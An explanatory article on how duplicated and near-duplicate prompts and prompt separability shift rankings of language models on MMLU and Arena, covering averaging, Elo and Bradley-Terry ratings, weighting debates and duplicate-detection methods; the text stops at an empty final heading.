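# Redundant evaluation prompts and prompt separability in rankings of language models

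## How model rankings are computed from prompts

Language models are programs that read and write text, and a ranking orders them by how well they answer a set of prompts. A prompt, or item, is one question or task that every model in an evaluation receives. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. Other rankings have no fixed set of prompts. On Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers.

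A ranking of models depends on the prompts as well as on the models. A prompt is redundant to the degree that it measures what other prompts in the set already measure. Redundant prompts give the skill they test more influence than anyone intended, and enough of them can reverse a ranking. Prompts also differ in separability, which is how far apart the models' results are on a given prompt, so some prompts distinguish between models better than others. Redundancy and separability both affect the ranking through the simple arithmetic used to compute it from the models' answers.

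### The average score

Evaluators start from a performance matrix, a table with one row per prompt and one column per model. Each cell holds that model's score on that prompt. In the invented example below, 1 means a correct answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| Prompt | Skill | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | algebra | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | algebra | 1 | 0 | 0 |
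| 4 | translation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The usual method is to average each model's column of scores and sort the models by their averages. Model A comes first with 0.75, then B, then C. A grader can also give scores between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for an essay, and the average works the same way.

### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

Many requests, such as writing a cover letter, have no answer key, but most people can say which of two responses they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the website of that name collects these preferences. A visitor submits a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before learning which models they were. Each prompt therefore reaches only two models, and the votes have to be combined to place all the models on one scale.

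The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each model a rating and ties the difference between two ratings to a probability of winning. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

The probability that a voter prefers one model's answer to another's is a logistic function of the difference between the models' ratings. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall list with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary in Chinese. The 24-point lead gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.06)), or 0.53, so voters who choose between the two should prefer Gemini's answer only about 53 times in 100, even though the models are six places apart.

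Classic Elo updates the ratings after every match. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), an evaluation of speech models, uses the rule: new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result). The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the logistic curve, and K controls the size of the update. *MTalk-Bench* starts every model at 1000 and sets K to 4. In the example, a win for Gemini would change both ratings by 1.9 points, and a win for Claude would change them by 2.1 because it is less expected.

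The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve but takes all the comparisons at once and finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, computes both kinds of rating and notes that Bradley-Terry works better when some pairs of models have been compared often and others hardly at all. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, points out that Elo ratings, unlike Bradley-Terry ratings, can change with the order of the matches. Chiang and colleagues had already replaced Elo with Bradley-Terry on Chatbot Arena for statistical reasons. News reports still call the scores Elo scores, which is harmless for most purposes.

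Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every model's rating leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena set its scale by fixing the rating of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. Sorting the models by rating gives the ranking. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks that the statistical uncertainty allows.

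The performance matrix also yields pairwise comparisons. On each prompt, the model with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each model. In the table, A beats B by 2.5 to 1.5, A beats C by 3 to 1, and B beats C by 2.5 to 1.5. A Bradley-Terry fit to these results puts A about 93 points above B, and B about 93 points above C. This order matches the order by average score. The two always match when scores are 0 or 1 and every pair of models is compared on every prompt, because a model's total wins then increase with its average score, and Bradley-Terry orders the models by total wins.

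### Implicit weight

The average counts every prompt equally, and the plain forms of Elo and Bradley-Terry do the same for every comparison. Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues write in *Spectral Ratings* that a model that excels in a crowded area of the prompt set gains a higher Elo rating solely from the volume of comparisons there.

What this does to skills becomes visible once the prompts are sorted by the skill they test. Let N be the number of prompts and n the number that test a given skill. Then

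benchmark score = sum over all skills of (n/N) × (average score on that skill).

This is the ordinary average with its terms grouped by skill. Model B in the table scores 1/3 on algebra and 1 on translation, so its average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.50, as before. The fraction n/N is the skill's implicit weight, which is the share of the final score that the skill receives because of how many prompts test it. Algebra has an implicit weight of 75% and translation 25% because three of the four prompts happen to be about algebra, not because anyone decided that algebra matters three times as much.

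For pairwise comparisons, the identity holds for win rates. Model A's overall win rate against model B is the average of its win rates against B on each skill, weighted by the share of their comparisons that test that skill. The logistic fit then converts these win rates into ratings nonlinearly, so a rating is not itself a weighted sum, but it still depends on the weights through the win rates.

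Real prompts often need several skills at once. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes each prompt as a list of skill shares that add up to 1. A word problem might be 0.6 arithmetic and 0.4 reading. Each model has a competence in each skill, and its advantage over another model on a prompt is the sum of their differences in competence, each multiplied by the prompt's share of that skill. The average advantage over all the prompts is the same sum calculated with the average prompt's shares. These shares therefore weight the skills as n/N does when each prompt tests one skill.

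Arena's one departure from the plain form is that, since July 2025, it has weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to how often such comparisons appear, because new models have fewer votes than old ones (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The aim, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to keep the scores unbiased however often the site shows a given model. This corrects for differences in how often models are compared, but not for the mix of prompts, which can change. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats converted into comparisons, and noted that these leaned toward longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following. The purpose of the change was to collect more votes, but it also increased the implicit weight of coding.

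### Averaging over questions or over subjects

The implicit weights of MMLU's subjects are very uneven. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 1,534 questions for professional law, or 10.9% of the total, and 100 for each of ten other subjects, including college mathematics, computer security and medical genetics. Those ten subjects combined have less weight than professional law.

An evaluator can instead average within each subject first and then average the 57 subject scores. Every subject then has a weight of 1/57, or 1.75%, but one question in college mathematics counts about 15 times as much as one in professional law. In the small table, weighting algebra and translation at 50% each changes the winner to B, which scores 0.67, compared with 0.50 for A and 0.17 for C.

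On MMLU itself the effect can be modest. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, computed both averages for six small open models. Every model scored higher on the subject average, by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points, and the order of the six did not change. The closest pair moved apart:

| Model | Question average | Subject average |
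|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.25% | 60.27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.23% | 59.54% |
| Gap | 0.02 points | 0.73 points |

Neither gap means much, because even the conventional calculation, which treats the questions as independent, gives each score an uncertainty of ±0.82 points. The six models are also an easy case because they differ widely in strength, and changing the weights mostly matters between models that are close.

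Averaging over subjects is no more neutral than averaging over questions, because the weights then depend on how the subjects are divided. MMLU has three physics subjects (conceptual, high school and college) and one for anatomy, so physics gets three times the weight of anatomy. Dividing the same questions differently would give different scores. Combining whole benchmarks raises the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a single statistical model to average scores from many benchmarks, acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would in effect double its weight.

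Subject labels may also fail to show which skill a question tests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimates the difficulty of every MMLU question from the results of 1,000 open models and concludes that the total score mostly reflects factual recall and gives reasoning less weight. The paper infers how much reasoning a question needs from features of its text, so the conclusion depends on how well those features measure that need. If the conclusion is right, weighting subjects equally would not correct the imbalance, since one subject can test both recall and reasoning.

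### Embeddings and model judges

Without hand-written labels, evaluators need a measure of text similarity to find prompts that test the same thing. They can get one from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kaisers and colleagues mention Gecko, which turns each prompt into 768 numbers. They treat each list as a vector and scale it to length 1.

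Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two embeddings. For arrows of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. With two numbers per text, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The arrows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0 and are at right angles. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1.

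When a prompt has no answer key, its answers need a grader, and human votes take time to collect. Many evaluations therefore use a language model as judge. The judge reads the prompt and one or two answers, then returns a score or a preference. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues described this as a recent trend, with GPT-4 replacing human raters. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare pairs of answers on a five-step scale from −1 to +1. They warn that a judge may favor its own answers, and that their results should not be read as an objective assessment of the leading models. The practice has since spread to narrower jobs. In October 2026, Arena began using a model judge to decide whether a failed command in a coding session was the AI agent's own mistake, because its fixed rules had flagged correct tests and missed hidden errors.

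### Agreement between two rankings

Changing the prompts or their weights produces a second ranking. Two common measures of how closely it matches the first both give 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of model pairs they put in the same order, subtracting the number they put in opposite orders, and dividing by the total number of pairs. In the small table, the question average gives the order A, B, C and the subject average gives B, A, C. These rankings agree on two pairs (A and C, B and C) and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

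Spearman's rho depends on how many places each model moves. With M models and no ties, it is 1 − 6D/(M(M² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared moves. In the same example, A and B each move one place and C does not move, so D is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

Because rho squares each model's change in rank, it reacts more strongly when a single model falls a long way. For example, four models might start in the order A, B, C, D. Moving the leader to last place gives B, C, D, A, while swapping first and third gives C, B, A, D. Each change reverses three of the six pairs, so tau is 0 for both, but rho is −0.2 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

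## How repeated prompts change a ranking, and when that is an error

A copy of a prompt adds no information about the models, but it still counts as another row in the average. Kaisers and colleagues show how few copies it takes to change a ranking with an example of five invented models and three prompts that test unrelated skills. The Peak Generalist is good at two of the skills and poor at the third. The Safe Generalist scores 0.2 on all three. Each of the three experts is perfect at one skill and useless at the other two.

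| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | With one copy of prompt 3 | With two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Generalist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Safe Generalist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expert 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Expert 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

On the original prompts, the Peak Generalist leads Expert 3 by 0.57 to 0.33. Adding one copy of the third prompt puts Expert 3 ahead by 0.50 to 0.45, and a second copy widens its lead, 0.60 to 0.38. The models stay the same, and only the implicit weight of the third skill changes, from 1/3 to 1/2 to 3/5.

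Repeated prompts also change pairwise ratings. With wins and ties counted as before, the Peak Generalist has 8 wins on the original three prompts, the Safe Generalist has 7, and each expert has 5. Adding two copies of the third prompt gives the Safe Generalist and Expert 3 13 wins each and the Peak Generalist 12. A Bradley-Terry fit would then tie the Safe Generalist with Expert 3 for first place, although the Safe Generalist never scores above 0.2. It beats the Peak Generalist by only 0.2 to 0.1 on the third prompt, but the fit ignores the size of the margin.

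### How many copies reverse an order

Suppose model A leads model B by d on average over N prompts. A's total lead is then N × d. Now add M copies of a prompt on which B leads A by g. Each copy takes g off A's total lead, so A's new average lead is

(N × d − M × g) / (N + M).

The order reverses when the top of this fraction falls below zero, which happens when

M > N × d / g.

In the toy example, N is 3, d is 0.233 and g is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.78 and one copy is enough to reverse the order. On a benchmark of 500 prompts where A leads by 0.02 on average and B leads by 1 on the copied prompt, ten copies produce a tie and the eleventh reverses the order. If B leads by only 0.5 on the copied prompt, the reversal takes more than 20 copies.

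The threshold can be very low when two models have similar scores. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B, the closest pair in the MMLU comparison described earlier, were 0.02 percentage points apart, or about three questions in 14,042. Five copies of a question that Gemma answers correctly and Qwen does not would put Gemma ahead.

The same formula holds for any M extra prompts, even if they are not exact clones, when g is B's average lead on them. Kaisers and colleagues simulated this case with 100 random base prompts and a growing cluster of near clones of one of them. A specialist scores close to 1 on the cluster and close to 0 elsewhere, while a generalist scores about 0.2 on the cluster and about 0.74 elsewhere. The formula gives a reversal at roughly 85 near clones, and in the simulation the specialist overtakes the generalist as the cluster approaches the size of the base set.

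If all the models score alike on a prompt, g is 0 and no number of copies can change the order. Adding a thousand copies of such a prompt shrinks a lead of 0.02 on 500 prompts to 0.007 but doesn't eliminate it. Copying every prompt the same number of times leaves the averages unchanged, though it makes them look more precise than they are. Distortion therefore depends on both repetition and separability, and repeating the prompts that separate models best distorts the ranking most. It also depends on which model the repeated prompts favor, because copies of a prompt on which A already beats B only increase A's lead. To lower a model's rank, an attacker would copy prompts it handles badly. Liu and colleagues pushed a leading model down an Elo ranking this way.

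### The argument that the change is an error

It is tempting to say that Expert 3's rise to first place is obviously a mistake. Spelled out, the argument for that has four steps:

1. A ranking should order models by how well they do across some range of tasks, and each kind of task has a proper weight in that range.
2. An average gives each kind of task a weight equal to its share of the prompts.
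3. Copying a prompt raises the share of its kind of task without changing that task's proper weight.
4. Copying therefore moves the average away from what the ranking should measure, and any reversal that results is an error.

The second step is arithmetic. The third fails if repetition is evidence of importance, for example because many people ask the same thing. The fourth holds only if the weights were right before the copying, or at least closer to right than after it.

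The toy example does not include that assumption. Let w be the proper weight of the third skill. The Peak Generalist's weighted score is 0.8 − 0.7w and Expert 3's is w. These are equal when w is 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47. Someone who needs the third skill for more than 47% of their work should choose Expert 3, and for that person the original ranking was misleading and the copies corrected it.

So whether a change in ranking is an error depends on a reference weighting, meaning the weights the skills ought to have. There are at least three positions on what those weights are.

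### Frequency, coverage or neither

The first position is that prompts should be weighted by how often they occur in real use. A person choosing a model wants to know how well it handles the requests they will make. If an evaluator draws prompts at random from such requests, the plain average estimates this, and repeated prompts reflect common requests. A company whose customers mostly ask how to reset a password should therefore test models on many nearly identical password questions, because removing them would make the average a worse guide.

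This argument is strong when the evaluator has the right sample of requests, but public leaderboards usually lack one. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) points out that the people who use Arena may not represent the needs of all users. It also notes that anyone can submit any prompt any number of times, so someone could raise a model's rating by sending many similar prompts that suit it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes a user base that leans toward developers, and mentions a released set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena's limit of 12,000 characters per prompt also kept out long documents, whatever the demand for them.

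What users ask also changes over time. Singh and colleagues report that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A rating that pools votes from the whole period therefore doesn't reflect the mix of prompts in any single month.

The same researchers simulated how this can change a ranking. Four models compete on two kinds of task, and the mix shifts from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second. If D stops receiving prompts halfway through, the final Bradley-Terry order differs from the one produced when all four models stay in, because D's rating still reflects the old mix.

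Even with a perfect sample, weighting prompts by frequency also doesn't account for how much each answer matters. People may ask for a birthday poem a thousand times for every question about a drug dose, but the answer about the dose can matter far more.

The second position gives every topic equal weight, however many prompts test it. The best argument for it is that nobody knows what the users of a general-purpose model will ask next year, and the number of benchmark questions on a topic is a poor guide, since compilers collect questions where they are easy to find. It therefore seems reasonable to ask how much of the whole range of topics a model can handle. Kaisers and colleagues take this view. They want a dense cluster of variations to contribute no more to the score than one unique concept does, so that a developer cannot gain much by training a model on the topic with the most prompts.

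Equal coverage would also make benchmarks easier to build. If a rating automatically discounts redundant prompts, evaluators can combine user logs and scraped exams without balancing them by hand. Marris and colleagues similarly argue that ratings that ignore copies would let evaluators include all their data.

The effect of weighting topics equally depends on how the topics are divided, as with MMLU's three physics subjects and one anatomy subject. Embeddings divide topics automatically, but they can also be wrong. Kaisers and colleagues acknowledge that if an embedding merges distinct concepts or separates synonyms, their ratings will reflect the mistake. They describe their method as replacing the bias of the prompt distribution with the bias of the embedding and its similarity measure. Equal weights also don't account for topics that are rare in a prompt set because few people need them.

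The third position is that no single weighting is correct. People use models for different things, so a translator and a programmer can need different rankings. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, want the evaluator, rather than the rating system, to set the task weights according to context. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, observe that any choice of weights implies assumptions about how the tasks are related. Equal weights could mean that the evaluator considers the tasks all equally different, all alike, or symmetrically related in some other way.

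On this view, the 47% threshold is the useful result to publish for the toy example, because it lets each reader decide. No threshold is needed when one model scores higher than another on every skill, since it then ranks higher under any weights. None of the five toy models outscores another on every skill, so every position in that ranking depends on the weights. The practical drawback is that many readers want one list, and publishing one means choosing weights, even unintentionally.

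The third position seems right in principle, and the other two can still serve as defaults. Frequency suits an organization that can sample its own requests. A reader who has no idea what the requests will be can use equal coverage, provided the topics are divided sensibly.

If someone compiling a benchmark accidentally pastes in the same exam question twice, the second copy reflects no demand or priorities and covers no new topic. A ranking reversal caused by such copies is an error under all three positions. The disagreement is about repetition that happens for a reason, as most repetition on Arena does.

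### Repeated prompts on Arena

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. The researchers turned each prompt into an embedding and counted it as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to an earlier prompt was at least 0.7. They chose that cutoff by reading pairs of prompts and judging when both were requests for the same thing. About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any previous day. The share falls at first, as the pool of past prompts grows, and then settles between 70% and 80%.

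Singh and colleagues measured repetition in 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to the models of Cohere, where most of the team works, between November 2024 and April 2025. They used these conversations because the datasets that Arena releases are already de-duplicated. De-duplication removed 20.14% of the prompts on average, with a peak of 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near clones. Their cutoff for a near clone was a similarity of 0.95, using a different embedding model from the other study's. The two studies therefore don't measure quite the same thing, but both suggest that roughly a fifth to a quarter of Arena's prompts repeat others.

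Arena attributes many of the duplicates to greetings, tester prompts and resubmissions by the same user. These sources differ considerably in how much demand they reflect and how much they can distort the ranking.

Variations of "hi" in different languages make up 2.1% of the data. People do greet chatbots, so greetings count as real use by the standard of frequency. They also have little effect on the ranking. If one model won every greeting vote in a direct comparison with another, the formula for copies shows that greetings could overturn a lead of at most about 7 rating points on all the other prompts. Models answer "hi" in much the same way, so g is small. A 60% win rate on greetings is more plausible, and it lowers the figure to about 1.5 points.

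Tester prompts are questions that users have found most models get wrong, such as how many r's are in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Users send them when a new model comes out. Arena reports a large drop in freshness in the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and many of the most common prompts were versions of the strawberry question.

Almost everyone who asks a chatbot to count the r's in "strawberry" is testing the model, so the question's frequency reflects curiosity about models more than demand for letter counting. The question could still be a fair test of care with details, but one or two such prompts would be enough. Users share these prompts because some models get them wrong, so their repetitions are also the most likely to distort a ranking. While some models answer correctly and others don't, g is large. If people ask the question more often whenever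 a model is released, new models probably receive it more often than established ones, which gives letter counting a different implicit weight for different models.

Many users send a prompt, vote, and then resubmit the prompt to get two new models. Arena considers this encouraging, since the same person judges more models on the same prompt and votes more consistently. This view has some merit, because only two models answer a prompt each time it is sent, so resubmitting it fills in more cells of the same row of the performance matrix and adds information. On a fixed benchmark, a copy only adds a duplicate row, since every model has already answered the prompt.

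Repeated prompts also give a user who asks the same question ten times ten times the weight of a user who asks it once, although the need behind the prompt is the same. Splitting one vote's weight among a user's repeats would keep the comparisons and remove the extra influence. It is hard to judge how much this matters, because Arena gives 65% both as the share of prompts that had appeared before and as the share that were unique. Arena reports that removing same-day repeats by the same user raises the unique share to 80%.

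The list omits a fourth kind of repetition, in which different people with the same practical need, such as a cover letter or an explanation of an error message, independently send similar prompts. This is the clearest case of repetition that reflects demand. An evaluator cannot use embeddings alone to distinguish it from many prompts sent by one determined user, because the texts look alike. The evaluator would also need to know who sent the prompts and when.

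De-duplication can therefore remove repeated prompts that reflect real user demand as well as those that are noise, and its effect on the ranking depends on the exact rule. Arena says its de-duplication policy applies to greetings in the final rankings, but it gives no rule for tester prompts or resubmissions, which are more likely to affect the order.

Repeated prompts could change the order of closely ranked models. If they make up 20% of the comparisons between two models, and one model wins 60% of the votes on them, that is enough to overturn the other model's lead of about 18 points on the remaining prompts. For comparison, first and seventh place on Arena's overall list were only 24 points apart in November 2026. The 60% is an assumption, however, and different kinds of repeated prompts may well favor different models, so their effects could cancel out.

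Singh and colleagues also worry that if next month's prompts resemble this month's, a developer with plenty of Arena data can train for them. They fine-tuned three versions of a small model on training data that was 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 hard Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The same three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, so the gain did not carry over to MMLU. The experiment tests training on similar prompts in general, so it can't show how much of the gain came from exact repeats. It does weaken the case for weighting prompts by their frequency on a public leaderboard, because a high score there may partly reflect familiarity with the site's usual questions.

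### Are prompts voters?

One objection to discounting repeated prompts at all comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter. The models' results on a task determine how it ranks them, and a voting rule combines the rankings from all the tasks. Elections normally count every ballot equally, so 60 voters with similar opinions still get 60 votes. By this argument, similar prompts should each count in full too.

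Liu and colleagues reject this conclusion, though they write that ignoring redundant votes is "in direct opposition to the spirit of social choice theory". Voting theory does address clones of candidates, which here are the models. Several of the rules that Lanctot and colleagues examine keep the same winner when someone enters near copies of a model, but Elo does not. In one of their examples, model A beats model C 90% of the time, but Elo predicts only 63% when the pool contains ten copies of a third model. These rules don't protect against copies of prompts, so Liu and colleagues consider the protection one-sided and too weak for a site where anyone can add prompts.

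An example from Lanctot and colleagues shows where the objection is right. Three competitors take part in five sports. Two of the sports produce the same order, C, A, B. The other three produce A, B, C; then A, C, B; then B, C, A. C finishes ahead of A in three of the five sports and ahead of B in three, so C beats each rival head to head. Now suppose an evaluator counts the two identical orders only once. C then ties with both A and B, while A beats B by three to one, and A moves into first place. That would be a mistake, because the two sports are different tasks even though they produced the same order, and each is separate evidence that C is good.

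The main reply, from Berriaud and Wattenhofer, is that benchmarks do not inherently require equal treatment of tasks. Voters count equally because they are people with a claim to an equal say in decisions that affect them. That reason does not apply to benchmark questions, so a question about French verbs can be given half the weight of another without any unfairness to the question. They argue that adding many tasks similar to an existing one unfairly favors models that happen to be good at it. If fairness applies here, it applies to the models and to the people who rely on the ranking.

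The reply works well for MMLU and less well for Arena, where users write the prompts, so discounting a common request also discounts the people who made it. But Arena's visitors differ from an electorate because they select themselves, can vote as often as they like, and produce a ranking that informs other people's choices instead of deciding something for the visitors. Their votes deserve weight to the extent that the visitors resemble the people who will use the ranking. In elections, the closer parallel to repeated prompts is one person voting under several names, and those ballots would not count in full under any theory of voting.

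Lanctot and colleagues raise a different objection. If a rating ignores copies of tasks, they argue, an evaluator cannot mark one task as more important than another, so they leave such ratings out of their framework. The objection is fair when repetition is the only way to express importance. But an evaluator can remove the copies and then give each remaining prompt a stated weight. Someone who believes that the third skill in the toy example deserves 60% can state that figure, and readers can see and dispute it more easily than if it came from two extra copies of a prompt.

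## Detecting redundant prompts by their text and by model results

Two prompts can be redundant because their text is identical, their meaning is similar, or the same models pass and fail them. An evaluator can find identical text by comparing characters and similar meaning by comparing embeddings. Finding correlated results requires answers from many models, which show whether the two prompts have similar rows in the performance matrix.

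Comparing prompts by their text often identifies different prompts as redundant than comparing them by model results. Two questions with almost the same wording can have different answers, while a question about tennis and one about ice hockey can both be addition problems.

### Identical text

Kaisers and colleagues searched MMLU for exact clones. They joined each question to its answer options, sorted the options so that copies with reordered options would still match, and compared the resulting texts. Of the 14,042 questions, 212 are exact clones, forming 106 pairs. Seventy-eight pairs have one copy under clinical knowledge and the other under college medicine. The other 28 pairs each fall within a single subject, including 11 in college physics and 11 in high school psychology.

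The 106 extra copies make up 0.75% of the benchmark. If one model scores 10 percentage points higher than another on the duplicated questions, the copies add about 0.08 points to its lead. That is more than the 0.02-point gap between Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B in the earlier comparison, but a tenth of the uncertainty in either score.

Exact matching needs no cut-off and almost never flags a pair wrongly, but it misses duplicates that differ by even one character. MMLU contains two copies of a question about the protons used in cancer therapy, and exact matching treats them as different questions because one has a stray space before a period.

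### Near clones and the choice of cut-off

Kaisers and colleagues looked for near clones by measuring the angle between the embeddings of each pair of questions, which is 0 degrees for identical texts. For each question, they took the angle to its nearest neighbor, then sorted these 14,042 angles from smallest to largest. Plotted in this order, the angles follow a nearly straight line for most of the benchmark and drop steeply at the low end, where questions have unusually close neighbors.

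The cut-off marks the start of that drop. Kaisers and colleagues fitted a straight line to the central 90% of the angles and calculated the standard deviation of the angles around it. They placed the cut-off where the curve falls more than four standard deviations below the line, at 27.4 degrees, or a cosine similarity of about 0.89. By this rule, 740 questions, or 5.3% of the benchmark, are clones, including the 212 exact ones.

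The cut-off of four standard deviations has no known rate of false alarms, because sorted angles don't vary around the line like normally distributed noise. If they did, fewer than one of the 14,042 questions would be expected to fall that far below it by chance. The cut-off also falls at 5.3%, almost exactly where the central 90% begins, so fitting the line to the central 80% might well have moved it. The rule is also relative to the benchmark, so if half of the questions were near clones, they would form the middle of the curve and count as normal.

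Kaisers and colleagues list seven pairs at evenly spaced ranks, from the closest near clone to the cut-off:

| Angle | Subject of the two questions | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1° | Protons in cancer therapy | A stray space |
| 11.2° | The country with the highest CO2 emissions | Per person in one, total in the other |
| 18.6° | The main source of the Earth's internal energy | Slightly different wording and options |
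| 22.7° | Price controls | A price ceiling in one, a price floor in the other |
| 24.8° | A Chinese emperor's letter to George III | Different questions about the same passage |
| 26.3° | Two statements in abstract algebra | One statement in common, one different |
| 27.4° | Where marginal cost meets average cost | Different wording for the same fact |

No single cut-off angle separates the true repeats from the rest. The CO2 questions are only 11.2 degrees apart, but the answer is Canada for emissions per person and Russia for total emissions. A model could easily get one right and the other wrong. The two questions about marginal cost test the same fact and are right at the cut-off, so there are probably other repeats just beyond it. Having a person read and sort the 740 flagged questions seems better than deleting them all.

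Other studies use different cut-offs. The two Arena studies described earlier used cosine similarities of 0.7 and 0.95, or angles of about 46 and 18 degrees, although angles from different embedding models aren't directly comparable. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at a chosen percentile of the distances between all pairs of prompts. At the 20th percentile, the closest fifth of all pairs count as redundant, even on a benchmark whose prompts have nothing in common. With the recommended settings, the method keeps 284 of 1,000 prompts from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It therefore treats more than 70% of those prompts as dispensable, whereas another method finds clones in about 5% of MMLU. Most of that difference comes from how the methods define redundancy.

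### Correlated results

Prompts can also be redundant when their texts have little in common, and only the models' results reveal this. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, made an early attempt to find such prompts. They used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Prompts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
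| ANLI | Decide whether a statement follows from a text | 1,200 | 12 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a scene | 1,005 | 13 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday multiple-choice questions | 1,221 | 14 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarize a news story | 1,150 | 8 |

They compared every pair of rows in each performance matrix. For right-or-wrong answers, the simplest of their three measures is Hamming similarity, the share of models with the same result on both prompts. If four models score 1, 1, 0, 0 on one prompt and 1, 0, 0, 0 on another, three of the four results match and the similarity is 0.75. The other two measures, Jaccard and cosine similarity, ignore models that fail both prompts.

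They then ran a permutation test, which compares the real data with shuffled copies. Shuffling each model's results across the prompts preserved its average score but moved its successes to random prompts. If the real rows were more alike than the shuffled ones, they concluded that the prompts were related.

On ANLI and CommonsenseQA, the most similar 5% of real pairs were significantly more alike than those in the shuffled data on all three measures. On HellaSwag, the difference appeared at the 75th percentile of similarity but not at the 95th. A test comparing the whole distribution of similarities was significant for all three. On CNN/Daily Mail, where a model's score is the overlap between its summary and a reference summary, the average similarity was also significantly higher in the real data.

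The test's results for average Hamming similarity have no meaning, because shuffling cannot change this average. A model that passes k of N prompts gets the same result on both prompts in k(k − 1)/2 + (N − k)(N − k − 1)/2 pairs, wherever its successes fall. The p-values of 0.52 to 0.60 that Ailem and colleagues report for this measure are therefore not evidence for or against a relationship.

The significant results have a more serious problem, because shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. Suppose half the prompts are easy, so that every model has a 90% chance of passing each one, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The prompts have nothing else in common. A model then gets the same result on two easy prompts, or on two hard ones, 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). After shuffling, every prompt has a 50% pass rate and the agreement falls to 50%. With 12 models, the 75th percentile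 of agreement drops from about 10 models to 7. The test would therefore find a significant relationship even on a benchmark with no redundant prompts.

Ailem and colleagues support the test by grouping similar rows into clusters. The clusters are tighter in the real data than in the shuffled data. On ANLI, the average clustering score is 0.52 for the real data and 0.21 for the shuffled data, where 1 would mean perfectly separate clusters. Easy and hard prompts would also form clusters, so this evidence has the same weakness. A better test would preserve the number of models that pass each prompt as well as each model's score. If model A passes prompt 1 and fails prompt 2, and model B does the reverse, swapping their results on those two prompts changes neither the prompts' pass counts nor the models' scores. Repeating such swaps many times shuffles the table without changing any prompt's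 difficulty.

### What the changes in rank and score show

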